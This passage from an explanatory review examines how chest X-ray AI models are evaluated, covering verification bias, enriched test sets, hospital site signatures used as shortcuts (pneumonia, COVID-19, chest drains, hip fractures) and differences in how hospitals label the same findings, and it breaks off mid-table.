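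*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023) describes a Danish test of software meant to report normal films without a radiologist. Of the 1,529 patients, 429 had normal films. The software detected more than 99% of abnormal films but cleared only 120 of the normal ones (28%), so it could have handled 7.8% of the workload. That share was 11.6% for outpatients and 6.2% for a group that included emergency patients, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*.

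The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* links the software's apparently better performance on outpatients to the large share of normal films in that group. That share could explain the whole gap. If the software cleared 28% of normal films in both groups, the figures would imply that 41% of outpatient films were normal, compared with 22% of the others. Those shares are consistent with the study overall, where 28% of all films were normal. Outpatients' normal films may also be easier to clear, but this can't be determined from the workload percentages.

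In the Munich study, CheXNet's AUC for pleural effusion was 0.90 on 563 upright films from the emergency unit and 0.76 on films of 166 mostly critically ill patients lying in bed. For consolidation, the AUCs were 0.87 and 0.67. Very ill patients often have several causes of cloudy lungs at once, so a film without consolidation can look much like one with it. Commercial tools also raise more false alarms on films that show several other abnormalities.

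But the two groups differed in more than how ill the patients were. The correct answers came from radiologists' readings of the film for the emergency patients, and from CT, which takes detailed cross-sectional X-ray images, for the critically ill. A trainee had also preselected the emergency films, perhaps favouring clear findings. The network's "infiltration" output did better on the critically ill (0.83 against 0.74), which sicker controls alone would not predict.

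These studies compare care settings, not teaching hospitals with general ones. To compare hospitals properly, researchers would need to use the same model and the same method of confirming diagnoses at each one, with some measure of how severe each patient's disease was.

### Verification bias

A chest X-ray often can't settle a diagnosis, so researchers like to check models against CT. But doctors order CT for only some patients, and the results of a study limited to those patients depend partly on whom the doctors chose to scan. Begg and McNeil (1988) list this incomplete verification among the main sources of bias in studies of new radiological tests.

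Suppose the same model, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, is used on the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia. Doctors see the model's output and send 60% of flagged patients for CT but only 10% of the others.

| | All 1,000 patients | The 185 who had CT |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, flagged | 80 | 48 |
| Pneumonia, missed | 20 | 2 |
| No pneumonia, flagged | 90 | 54 |
| No pneumonia, cleared | 810 | 81 |
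| Sensitivity | 80% | 96% |
| Specificity | 90% | 60% |

Sensitivity looks much better than it is because most of the missed cases never had a CT. Specificity looks much worse than it is because most of the correctly cleared patients didn't have one either. Dividing each count by the share of its group that had CT corrects both; for example, 48 / 0.6 = 80 and 2 / 0.1 = 20. This works only if doctors chose whom to send for CT based on the model's output alone. If they also sent patients who looked ill, the two missed cases that had a CT would not represent the other 18.

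The correction also requires knowing how many people had an X-ray. In *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, Damar and Yaman (2026) studied 920 emergency patients at a teaching hospital in Mardin, Türkiye, all of whom had a CT within four hours of the X-ray. Three-quarters of the patients had at least one of the eight findings that the software looked for. Damar and Yaman had no count of all the adults X-rayed during the study, so they could not calculate what share went on to have a CT. Emergency doctors could see the software's output in routine practice, and Damar and Yaman acknowledge that it may have influenced who was scanned. The software's sensitivity, which ranged from 58% for fluid in the lungs to 91% for pneumothorax, was measured in patients whom doctors thought worth a CT.

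Choosing patients who had a CT scan can also make a test harder. A doctor may treat an obvious pneumonia without further imaging and scan the patient whose X-ray is unclear, which leaves out the easy cases. CT also reveals disease that no reader could see on the X-ray. Gipson, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs*, tested a different program on 1,404 injured patients in Melbourne, all X-rayed lying down and scanned within 24 hours. It found only 39% of the pneumothoraces. They contrast this with a pooled sensitivity of 70% in a meta-analysis of earlier work, and note that most earlier studies took radiologists' reading of the same X-ray as the correct answer, so a pneumothorax that the radiologists could not see did not count against the software.

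The software in Mardin was also judged against CT and found 91% of pneumothoraces, so the choice of reference is not the whole explanation. The Mardin patients were able to have a standard PA film, and Damar and Yaman excluded portable films and anyone who had a chest drain inserted before the CT. Human readers also did worse in Melbourne, where the radiologists' reports mentioned 33% of pneumothoraces, than in Mardin, where an emergency physician spotted 51%. The readers differed in training, but the fact that both humans and software did worse in Melbourne suggests that its films were harder.

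Gipson and colleagues' program still had an AUC of 0.93. It ranked patients well, but its threshold was so strict that it gave only two false alarms among 1,229 patients without a pneumothorax.

### Enriched test sets

If a finding appears in 1% of films, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten examples, too few to measure sensitivity well. Researchers therefore often enrich a test set with extra films that show the finding. If they choose the cases at random from all the cases, and the controls at random from all the controls, sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay the same on average, but average precision rises. For a model with an AUC of 0.76 in the bell-curve calculation, average precision is about 0.04 at a prevalence of 1% and about 0.46 at 20%.

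Enrichment that favours clear examples also changes the case mix. Both problems arise in the CXR-LT 2026 competition, where Dong and colleagues tested models on six findings without giving them any labelled examples of those findings. The internal test used 305 films from San Juan, and the external test used the 79 selected NIH films. All three teams had a higher average precision on the NIH films, although external tests usually give lower scores.

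| Team | Average precision, San Juan | Average precision, NIH | AUC, San Juan | AUC, NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.436 | 0.514 | 0.767 | 0.840 |
| B | 0.272 | 0.385 | 0.647 | 0.629 |
| G | 0.241 | 0.258 | 0.560 | 0.525 |

A reader needs to know the chance level at each hospital before comparing the scores. For a single finding, the chance level is roughly its prevalence, so for all six findings it is the mean of their prevalences.

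| Finding | San Juan (305 films) | NIH (79 films) |
|---|---|---|
| Scoliosis (curved spine) | 80.3% | 35.4% |
| Goitre (enlarged thyroid) | 8.2% | 13.9% |
| Bulla (large air pocket in the lung) | 4.9% | 26.6% |
| Osteopenia (thin bone) | 4.3% | 1.3% |
| Adenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes) | 3.3% | 19.0% |
| Infarction (lung tissue that has lost its blood supply) | 0% | 3.8% |
| Mean | 20.2% (five findings) | 16.7% (six findings) |

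The San Juan mean leaves out infarction because precision has no meaning for a finding with no cases. Random guessing would therefore score about 0.20 at San Juan and 0.17 at the NIH. Team A scored 2.2 times chance at San Juan and 3.1 times chance at the NIH, so the gap is wider after allowing for chance.

The class shares still help to explain the gap, because the mean doesn't show how unevenly they are spread. At San Juan, four-fifths of the films show scoliosis. Guessing scores 0.80 on that finding, so a model can gain at most 0.20. The other four findings are so rare there that even a fairly good ranking yields a low average precision. The NIH films are spread more evenly. In large samples with these class shares, a model with an AUC of 0.76 on every finding at both hospitals would have a mean average precision of about 0.32 at San Juan and 0.36 at the NIH. The teams' actual gains were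 0.08, 0.11 and 0.02, so the shares could account for a good part of them.

Unlike average precision, AUC does not depend on how common each finding is, and it rose only for team A. Teams B and G had slightly lower AUCs on the NIH films than on the San Juan films, although their average precision was higher. AUC is still an imperfect comparison because every film in both sets shows at least one of the six findings, so neither set has healthy controls. At San Juan, a model looking for goitre has to distinguish it mostly from scoliosis, while at the NIH the controls also include many patients with bullae and enlarged lymph nodes.

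Dong and colleagues suggest that their selection may have kept the more obvious examples. Two radiologists independently read 159 NIH films whose reports pointed to one of the findings. Both confirmed a finding in 30 films. They disagreed on another 53, and a third radiologist accepted 49 of those. About half of the candidates were excluded. This procedure removes films on which nobody can see the finding, which should make the test easier. But the first two readers had disagreed on 49 of the final 79 films, so most of the set was not obvious.

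The images differed too. AP films made up 18% of the NIH set and 2% of the San Juan set, and the NIH images were smaller and brighter on average. With so few films, chance may matter as much as any of these differences. Only one NIH film shows osteopenia, yet that finding counts for a sixth of the average score. Ranking that film first adds 0.17 to the average, while ranking it tenth adds 0.02, a difference larger than any team's gain.

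## How models recognise the hospital and use it as a clue

A chest X-ray contains features unrelated to disease that reveal which hospital took it, such as the style of the side marker or the way the machine processes the image. These features make up its site signature. If pneumonia is far more common at one hospital than at another, a network trained on X-rays from both can score well by recognising the hospital. The site signature is then a shortcut, meaning a clue that is associated with the disease in the training data but is not a sign of it.

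### The same network trained at different hospitals

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 frontal films from three hospital systems with very different patients.

| | NIH Clinical Center | Mount Sinai | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 12,904 | 3,683 |
| Mean age | 46.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| Films labelled pneumonia | 1,353 (1.2%) | 14,515 (34.2%) | 39 (1.0%) |

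The researchers started with a network pretrained to classify everyday photographs, shrank every film to 224 by 224 pixels, and trained one copy on NIH films, one on Mount Sinai films and one on both. They kept the Indiana films for external testing. The table gives each copy's AUC for pneumonia on films not used to train it.

| Training films | NIH test films | Mount Sinai test films | Both together | Indiana films |
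|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The score of the network trained at the NIH fell from 0.750 to 0.695 when it was tested on films from Mount Sinai, and the score of the one trained at Mount Sinai fell from 0.802 to 0.717 on films from the NIH. Neither score fell significantly on films from Indiana (P = 0.58 and P = 0.27), but this is weak evidence that the networks transferred well, because only 39 Indiana films had pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the Mount Sinai network at Indiana runs from 0.674 to 0.838, which is consistent with either a larger drop than at the NIH or no drop.

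The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new films from the same two hospitals and 0.815 at Indiana, a significant difference. But 0.815 was the best of the three Indiana scores, so training on two hospitals may well have helped. The 0.931 is odd because the same network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's films alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, about the same as the networks trained at a single hospital. The extra accuracy appears only when films from the two hospitals are ranked against each other.

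### How well the hospital alone predicts pneumonia

Imagine a program that ignores the picture and gives every Mount Sinai film one score and every NIH film a lower one. Let *a* be the share of pneumonia films that come from Mount Sinai, and *b* the share of films without pneumonia that do. Now draw one film with pneumonia and one without. The program orders them correctly if the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH, which happens with probability a(1 − b). If both come from the same hospital, the scores tie, and a tie counts as half. The probability of a tie is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Adding the two parts gives

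AUC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½(1 + a − b)

In the full collection, a = 14,515 / 15,868 = 0.915 and b = 27,881 / 138,648 = 0.201, so the AUC is 0.857. Zech and colleagues tried such a program on their test films and got 0.861. The result is slightly higher because pneumonia was a little more common in Mount Sinai's test films than in its full collection, at about 36% judging by the study's accuracy figures. With that share, the formula also gives about 0.861.

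A program that uses no information from the lungs therefore scores higher than either single-hospital network does on films from its own hospital. Its method also accounts for most of the 0.931. In about 74% of the pairs in the mixed test set, a Mount Sinai film with pneumonia is compared with an NIH film without it. The AUCs in the table imply that the network trained at both hospitals ordered roughly 98% or more of those pairs correctly. Only a quarter of the pairs come from a single hospital, and on those it did no better than the single-hospital networks.

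A mixed test set can inflate the AUC even if the network could not have learned to tell the hospitals apart. The network trained only at Mount Sinai scored 0.862 on the mixture, well above its 0.802 and 0.717 on the separate hospitals. Presumably it gave Mount Sinai's films higher scores on average, perhaps because those patients were sicker, and this raised the AUC on the mixture. A high AUC on pooled films is therefore poor evidence of accuracy at any one hospital.

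The odds of pneumonia in the training data are 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at the NIH, a 43-fold difference, so a network has to take the hospital into account to give correct probabilities for that mixture. This becomes a problem when somebody uses the network at a third hospital, where the signature doesn't help predict pneumonia, or at one of the two after its pneumonia rate has changed.

The formula also shows how well a film's source alone predicts a finding in a merged dataset, before any model is trained. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports about 192,000 frontal films in CheXpert, of which 40.3% show a pleural effusion, and about 100,000 in PadChest, of which 6.0% do. A program given only the source of each film would score 0.69 for effusion on the merged dataset.

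### What the signature consists of

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test films (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%).

Some of the features that identify a hospital are easy to see. Radiographers put a small metal marker at the edge of the field to show which side of the patient is which, and hospitals use different markers. Heat maps of the network's decisions highlighted these markers and the corners of the film. But blacking out the markers would not have hidden the hospital. The last layers of the network divide the film into a grid of 49 regions. In a sample of 100 NIH films, an average of 36 regions per film were each enough on their own to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, and no film had fewer than 21 such regions.

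That result is a little less striking than it sounds, because each cell of such a grid is computed from a much larger area of the film than the patch it represents. Compton and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training a network only on a square cut from the centre of each film, where there are normally no markers or text. With 128 by 128 pixels out of 224 by 224, the network identified which of four public collections (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest) a film came from 99.4% of the time. With 8 by 8 pixels, it was still right 73% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and it separated films in the first two collections from films in the other two 99.6% of the time.

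An 8-pixel square from the middle of a chest can't show much anatomy, so the signature must lie largely in brightness, contrast or fine texture. Those depend on the machine and the hospital's image processing, but also on the research teams that prepared the files, who each shrank, converted and compressed the films differently. Some of what looks like a hospital's signature in public datasets may therefore come from this preparation, and would be absent from the images a model receives inside the hospital.

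X-rays can also differ recognisably between departments of the same hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether portable films from Mount Sinai came from inpatient wards or the emergency department. It classified all 5,805 ward films and all 449 emergency films correctly. The researchers later found that the wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The archive also stored the emergency films with the greyscale inverted, so that air looked white, and with distinctive text about side and machine type. The researchers noticed these differences only when they went through the images by hand.

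### Foundation models

Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large network trained once on a huge image collection. Other teams then run films through it and train a small classifier on the embedding, the list of numbers it produces for each film. Training the foundation model on images from many hospitals might be expected to make its embeddings insensitive to the differences between them.

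The evidence on this is indirect. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues compared 18 public models, some trained on chest X-rays and others on different kinds of medical image or on everyday photographs. For each film, they listed the ten films with the most similar embeddings under each model, then counted how many films each pair of models had in common. On average, two models shared fewer than one of the ten. The overlap depended more on the films' dataset and on whether they were AP or PA than on the disease they showed.

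That suggests the source of an X-ray still affects these models, but it does not show how accurately anyone could identify the hospital from an embedding.

There is direct evidence that smaller networks trained on a disease encode which hospital a film came from. Compton and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the embeddings of each of 90 networks, one for each combination of nine labels and ten choices of training hospitals. For every network, the classifier separated the hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals whose films were not in the network's training data. The same embeddings gave only 70% to 80% accuracy on the disease the network was trained to detect.

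### Readable is different from used

These classifiers show that information about the hospital is available, but they don't prove that a diagnostic model relies on it. A network's embedding can encode the X-ray machine's manufacturer while the final layer gives it no weight, just as a radiologist can read a patient's name on a film without letting it affect the diagnosis.

The clue may also be worthless even when a model can identify it perfectly. In the Mount Sinai films, pneumonia prevalence was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, a significant difference. But 28,841 of the 31,076 portable films came from the wards, so nearly all films, with or without pneumonia, had the same signature. By the formula above, ranking films by department alone gives an AUC of 0.51, so a network has almost nothing to gain from the clue, at least in that mixture.

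To find out whether networks use a clue, researchers have to change something and see how the predictions change. Zech and colleagues changed the training data, drawing five sets of 20,000 patients, 10,000 from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%, equal among men and women, but the sets differed in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The middle column below gives the AUC for predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone, calculated with the formula.

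| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | Hospital alone | Internal test | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the internal score and the external score, from Indiana, were practically the same (0.739 and 0.732, P = 0.88). As the difference in prevalence grew, the internal score rose and the Indiana score fell. The Indiana score probably fell because the network raised its pneumonia estimate for any Indiana film that happened to look like one from the high-prevalence hospital, which added noise to the ranking.

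The rise in internal scores is well established. The fall in Indiana scores is less certain, because all five rest on the same 39 positive films and the intervals for the best and worst overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730). All four unbalanced sets did worse than the balanced one, which is some evidence of a real fall, but the sets also differ in how many of their pneumonia films come from each hospital. In the top row, 99% of them come from Mount Sinai, so that network learned what pneumonia looks like almost entirely from that hospital's patients and labels.

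Those labels are the study's other weak point. Mount Sinai's films came without any, so Zech and colleagues labelled 405 reports by hand and trained a program on them to label the rest. It counted a film as positive if the radiologist raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the ones behind the NIH and Indiana labels. Some of Mount Sinai's 34.2% pneumonia prevalence therefore comes from the labelling. The rest reflects the patients, since most of the Mount Sinai films were portable films of inpatients and all of the Indiana films were of outpatients. A network can use a gap in prevalence as a shortcut whether it comes from the patients or the labels, but the site signature alone can't explain the drop from 0.802 to 0.717.

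In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) tested when networks use a clue that they can read. They first trained networks to identify patients' traits from X-rays. The AUC for sex was between 0.96 and 1.00 on three datasets, and the AUC for having a pacemaker was 0.97. They then trained networks on data in which a trait and a diagnosis always went together, and tested them on patients in whom the two were not linked. With sex as the clue, the AUC for heart failure among 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for a network whose training data had no such link. For pneumonia, it was 0.53 against 0.78 on MIMIC-CXR, and 0.63 against 0.82 on CheXpert.

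The pacemaker was one of the easiest traits to read but did no measurable harm, possibly because only 9% of the patients had one.

The same team imitated differences in image processing by slightly blurring the films, using one strength of blur for patients with heart failure and another for those without. They tried three pairs of strengths, which a network could tell apart with AUCs of 0.98, 0.85 and 0.73. With the two pairs that were easiest to tell apart, tying the blur to the diagnosis made the network significantly worse at diagnosing heart failure. A site signature acts in a similar way, and the result suggests that a network uses a clue when the clue is strongly tied to the label and easier to see than the disease.

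Compton and colleagues tested whether models were using the hospital as a shortcut by examining which patients they misclassified. If pneumonia is more common at hospital A than at hospital B, a model that relies on the hospital will do better on sick patients from A and healthy patients from B, and worse on healthy patients from A and sick patients from B. A model that had only become better at detecting pneumonia would not be expected to get worse on any of these groups. They compared networks trained on data from one hospital with networks trained on data from two, and found 47 cases in which adding the second hospital lowered accuracy in the worst-served group. In 37 of these cases (79%), the errors shifted in the pattern expected from the shortcut.

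### Hip fractures and the scanner

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) studied the same question in hip X-rays, for which they had much more detailed records than public chest datasets offer. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* used 23,602 films, 3% of which showed a fracture, from 9,024 Mount Sinai patients. For each film, they had five facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 about how the hospital handled the X-ray, such as the scanner, the department, the technician and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

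Networks predicted all 20 variables from the film better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner's model, 0.98 for its manufacturer, 0.79 for the priority mark and 0.78 for the fracture itself. A separate calculation that used only data on how the hospital handled the film predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the picture did not improve the prediction.

To see what the fracture model relied on, the researchers tested the same model on several sets of patients. They kept all 207 fracture films in each set and added about as many films without a fracture, chosen at random at first and then to resemble the fracture films more and more closely.

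| How they chose the films without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex | 0.76 |
| Same age, sex, body mass index, pain and falls | 0.67 |
| All of these and the same hospital handling | 0.52 |

Once scanner, department, priority and the other variables were the same in both groups, the model performed at about chance level (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Some drop is expected whenever controls come to resemble cases (a spectrum effect), but a model that could detect fractures would still detect them in a matched group, and this one apparently couldn't. Matching only on age and sex, as researchers usually do if they match at all, would not have revealed the problem.

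I would be wary of generalising from this to neural networks as a whole.

Badgeley and colleagues ran each film through a network trained on everyday photographs, reduced the output to the ten numbers that captured most of the variation between films, and fitted a basic statistical model to those numbers to predict fractures. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers, so the fracture model had little information unrelated to the scanner. It also had only 572 fracture films to learn from.

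Gale and colleagues in Adelaide trained a stronger network that passed the same test. They used twice as many films, 12% of them with fractures. Another network first found the hip joint, and they cropped each film to it, keeping the crop at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The AUC was 0.99 on both randomly chosen and matched controls, although the Adelaide records had fewer variables to match on. Cropping removes the edges of the film, where markers and text sit, and the higher resolution keeps fine fracture lines visible.

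Badgeley and colleagues also describe a problem that remains even when a model is used only in the hospital where it was trained. A doctor who gets a high score from the model will usually combine it with what she knows about the patient, such as that he is 85 and has just fallen. If the score already reflects the patient's age and the priority of the order, the doctor counts the same evidence twice. In their simulation, treating the model's output and the patient's details as independent evidence gave an AUC of 0.84, while a model that used the image and the details together reached 0.86.

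### COVID-19 films from separate sources

The shortcut is most extreme when every sick patient comes from one source and every healthy one from another. Many early datasets for detecting COVID-19 had this design because films of the new disease were scarce and researchers took them from wherever they could. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Its 408 positive films came from an online collection of images from scientific publications and websites, and its negatives came from ChestX-ray14. In the formula above, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so recognising the source gives an AUC of 1.

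DeGrave and colleagues' networks did very well on held-out films from this dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on films from Spain. The researchers then reversed the experiment, training on the Spanish films. The same research team had published both the positives and the negatives, all from the Valencia region, so they expected these networks to generalise better. The networks again did well on held-out films from their own dataset and poorly on films from elsewhere. The Spanish negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, and the two groups dated from different years.

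The researchers considered other explanations for the gap in performance. Simpler networks lost as much performance as complex ones. The Spanish source defined COVID-19 by laboratory tests, while the other consisted of published examples, which probably showed the disease more clearly. The gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish films as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

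The most direct evidence comes from editing the films. The researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative film and compared the effect with swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. The new marker raised the log-odds of COVID-19 on the negative film by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million, and lowered them on the positive film by 5.63. Moving the shoulders and collarbones of a negative film to its top corners, where they tended to appear in positive films, raised the log-odds by 6.57. These figures come from individual films, so they prove that the networks used the clues but don't show how much of the overall accuracy depended on them.

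Alex DeGrave told the University of Washington's computer science department, the Allen School (2021), that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, possibly only for research.

Careful collection helps remove these clues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors for particular image properties and tests whether their output separates positive from negative films. Sharpness and contrast both did so in COVIDx, a widely available dataset that computer scientists assembled, but neither did in three datasets that medical professionals curated. These tests can still miss shortcuts based on properties that nobody thought to check.

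DeGrave and colleagues found that networks which learned to recognise a patient's sex, or whether a film was AP or PA, could do so at new hospitals too. They warn that if COVID-19 is more common in men everywhere, or if sicker patients everywhere have AP films, a model can use these clues and still pass an external test.

### Chest drains and pneumothorax

The chest drain, which misled the network in the Munich study, is the best-studied clue of this kind. Most hospitals use drains, so the clue still works at a new hospital, but it fails with untreated patients.

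*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then recorded which films in the whole test set showed a drain, and 80% of those with a pneumothorax did. The network's AUC was 0.94 for pneumothorax cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without, while its overall AUC of 0.87 matched the published result.

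Those three AUCs aren't quite consistent. If both groups of cases had the same controls, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the two groups' AUCs, about 0.91, so the comparisons must have differed in some way. The gap between the groups also doesn't prove by itself that the network relied on drains, since doctors tend to drain larger pneumothoraces, which are easier to see. The Munich test is stronger evidence of this because it also varied whether the controls had a drain.

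Drains are hard to study because the large datasets don't label them, so researchers often train a second network to find them. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), the detector found every drain in its test films, with an overall accuracy of 97.1%. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), the detector for CheXpert had an AUC of only 0.84 on 60 test films, and the researchers kept only the films it classified most confidently. Mislabelled drains blur the difference between films with and without drains, while discarding the doubtful films leaves a set in which drains are unusually easy to see.

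A network can learn to detect a pneumothorax without relying on the chest drain. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) first located the lungs, then classified the patches most likely to contain a pneumothorax, and identified drains separately. They report comparable performance on films with and without drains, and their system found cases of pneumothorax that had gone unnoticed in a large collection of past examinations.

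## How labels for the same finding differ between hospitals

Two hospitals with identical patients and machines could still give the same film different labels. This labelling shift arises between the radiologist's first look at a film and the yes-or-no label recorded in the dataset. It is a separate problem from shortcut learning, which can occur even when every training label is correct.

### From one film to its labels

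Suppose an emergency doctor orders an X-ray for a 70-year-old with a cough and asks about pneumonia. The film shows a faint pale area at the base of the right lung and a slightly enlarged heart. The radiologist writes "right basal opacity, possibly pneumonia or atelectasis" (atelectasis is partly collapsed lung) and does not mention the heart, which looked the same last year.

Radiologists often leave out findings that are already known or that don't matter to the doctor who ordered the film, as Oakden-Rayner (2019) points out in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*. At San Juan, according to Bustos and colleagues, whether a radiologist mentioned a pacemaker or an old bone change depended on the clinical context, the requesting department and the radiologist's workload. As a result, a hospital's labels may rarely include a finding that is common on its films.

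Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, asked radiologists to review 2,160 examinations from MIMIC-CXR. The reviewers saw an enlarged heart in 1,080 of them, but the dataset's labels were positive for only 14 of those. The original radiologist had ruled out an enlarged heart in 55 of the other 1,066 and hadn't mentioned one in the report for the remaining 1,011.

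These figures probably exaggerate the problem in MIMIC-CXR as a whole, because more than nine in ten of the sampled examinations were labelled "no finding", compared with a third of the full collection. The reviewers may also have counted milder enlargement than the original radiologists did.

Knowing a patient's history can also add findings to a report. For *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), Fytas, Selby and colleagues had two radiologists label 650 films from Cambridge, England, without the reports, and separately label the reports without the films. A senior radiologist settled disagreements about the films. Across 12 findings, 59% of the positive image labels were negative in the reports, and 40% of the positive report labels were negative on the images. The senior radiologist attributed many mismatches to missing clinical history. A radiologist who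 sees only the film may call a pale area an opacity, while one who knows about the patient's illness may call it consolidation.

Next, software or a human annotator has to turn "possibly pneumonia or atelectasis" into labels. At San Juan, the physicians labelled every diagnosis in a list of possibilities, so they would have marked this film positive for both. The CheXpert program would mark both as uncertain and leave each user to decide how to treat those labels. The NIH program discounts negated and uncertain mentions and outputs only yes or no, so it would probably mark neither. The program that Zech and colleagues trained for Mount Sinai would count the film as pneumonia. None of the four would record the enlarged heart.

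The labels also depend on which part of the report the annotator or software uses. Fytas and colleagues had radiologists label the descriptive and concluding sections of reports on 735 MIMIC-CXR films separately. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa between the two sections averaged only 0.31 over four common findings, although the same radiologist wrote both. Agreement also depends on how uncertain labels are treated, so *VisualCheXbert* (2021) calculates it twice, once as if every uncertain label matched and once as if none did.

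The choice of labelling program matters less. Johnson and colleagues ran two programs on the same MIMIC-CXR reports, and Cohen and colleagues calculate that the programs disagreed on at most 2.6% of films for any finding. The disagreement is larger among positive films. One program labelled 3,743 films as showing an enlarged heart, and the other labelled 3,275.

Hospitals also differ in vocabulary. The NIH collection labels "infiltration" separately from consolidation and pneumonia, but Oakden-Rayner found no visual pattern that explained why a film had one of these labels instead of another. At San Juan, "infiltrates" is a parent category that includes consolidation and interstitial patterns (changes in the tissue between the air spaces). CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR have no infiltration label.

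Human annotators also follow different procedures. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) describes labels from several sites. Radiologists in Nagoya labelled each film using both the image and the finished report, and the researchers excluded findings that remained indeterminate. In TAIX Ray, a collection of bedside films, the labels came from itemised reports that doctors filled in during routine care. The researchers matched the label names only afterwards.

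### Relabelling the same films

Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, checked the NIH labels by looking at 50 films for each label and judging whether the finding was visible, first by a permissive rule and then by one closer to clinical practice. The table gives the share of films on which the finding was visible. The last column gives the accuracy that Wang and colleagues reported for their software, which they measured against reports from Indiana.

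| NIH label | Visible, permissive rule | Visible, clinical rule | Software against reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 74% | 70% | 93% |
| Cardiomegaly | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Infiltration | 66% | 36% | 74% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | not reported |

Emphysema did so badly because 86% of the films showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin, instead of the lung disease. The other gaps are harder to interpret because a single radiologist working from shrunken images also makes mistakes. But in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, Cheplygina and colleagues (2023) compared the NIH labels with three later sets of expert labels and found at best moderate agreement, with little or none for pneumonia, consolidation and oedema. Two radiologists also disagreed with many of the CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR labels they reviewed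 for Rafferty and Rajan.

Cohen and colleagues compared the NIH pneumonia labels with new labels for the same films from a competition run by the Radiological Society of North America. The F1 score between the two sets was 10%. F1 is twice the number of films labeled positive in both sets, divided by the total number of positives in the two sets.

Much of that disagreement comes from different definitions of pneumonia. In the competition, a radiologist looked at each film for a lung opacity, and Cohen and colleagues counted any such opacity as pneumonia. They list 9,555 positives, but the competition's file has one entry per marked opacity, so the number of films is nearer 6,000. Only about 1,350 films in the NIH collection have the pneumonia label. Even if all of them were among the 6,000, F1 could not exceed 2 × 1,350 / (1,350 + 6,000) = 37%. The 10% is far below that maximum, so the two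 sets of labels also disagree about which films are positive.

Radiologists also often disagree about pneumonia when they see only the images. In *CheXNet* (2017), four radiologists labelled 420 NIH films, and their average F1 was 0.387 when each was compared with the other three and with the paper's neural network. A labelling program can't make pneumonia labels more consistent than the doctors' own judgements.

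### Models trained at one hospital and tested at others

Cohen and colleagues began by asking why a network trained on NIH films did better on films from Spain than on NIH films for some findings, and much worse for others. The comparison uses AUCs from their conference slides.

| Finding | NIH films | San Juan films |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Nodule | 0.81 | 0.74 |
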